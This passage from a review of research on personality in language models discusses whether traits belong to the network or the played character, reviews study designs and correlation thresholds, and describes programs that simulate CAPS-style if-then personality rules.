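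Another difficulty is deciding what counts as the person when the subject is a neural network. A child at the camp was the same child in every situation, but a single network can play a nurse in one conversation and a pirate in the next. Suppose two models each play a timid character and a bold one, and both score 2 for boldness as the timid character and 8 as the bold one. If each model counts as a person, the two do not differ and the situation explains all the variation in scores, but if each character counts as a person, personality explains all of it.

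Liu and Shao and their colleagues treated each model as a person. This gave them only nine cases, so a correlation between two situations had to reach about .67 to be statistically significant. Kocielnik and colleagues instead calculated correlations within each model, across 54 combinations of instructions and technical settings. They also gave the models described characters to play, which made self-reports more stable from one conversation to another but did not make the models' behaviour match those reports.

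The training experiments do not settle whether a model's traits belong to the network or depend on the context. Wu and colleagues found that a trained belief remained when they gave the model another role, which suggests that the belief belonged to the network. In Dubiński's experiments, however, a request to format an answer as code was enough to bring out a different character.

### Programs built to imitate CAPS

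Some programs have an if-then structure because their designers put it there. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate participants in psychology experiments. The model first turns a participant's profile into five trait scores and a list of rules, for example that a risk of betrayal reduces cooperation. It then works out the participant's state in the situation, including arousal and trust, and chooses a response based on that state.

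On two families of classic experiments, this procedure matched the human results better than describing the participant to the model did. But those were group results, such as how many people cooperate, so the match provides little evidence about any individual's if-then pattern. It also shows only that the procedure is useful, because a language model that answers without these steps may work quite differently, and so may a person.

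*Towards Human-Like Interaction* (Lan, 2026) describes a separate module that stores an artificial character's traits, moods and experiences and makes decisions for a language model to put into words. Lan cites CAPS and Whole Trait Theory as motivation but says that they do not prescribe the module's rules. The module and a language model given only a description of the character chose the same basic action in 62 of 64 matched decisions. An elaborate inner personality and a short description can evidently produce nearly the same behavior, so one could not tell from behavior alone which had produced it.
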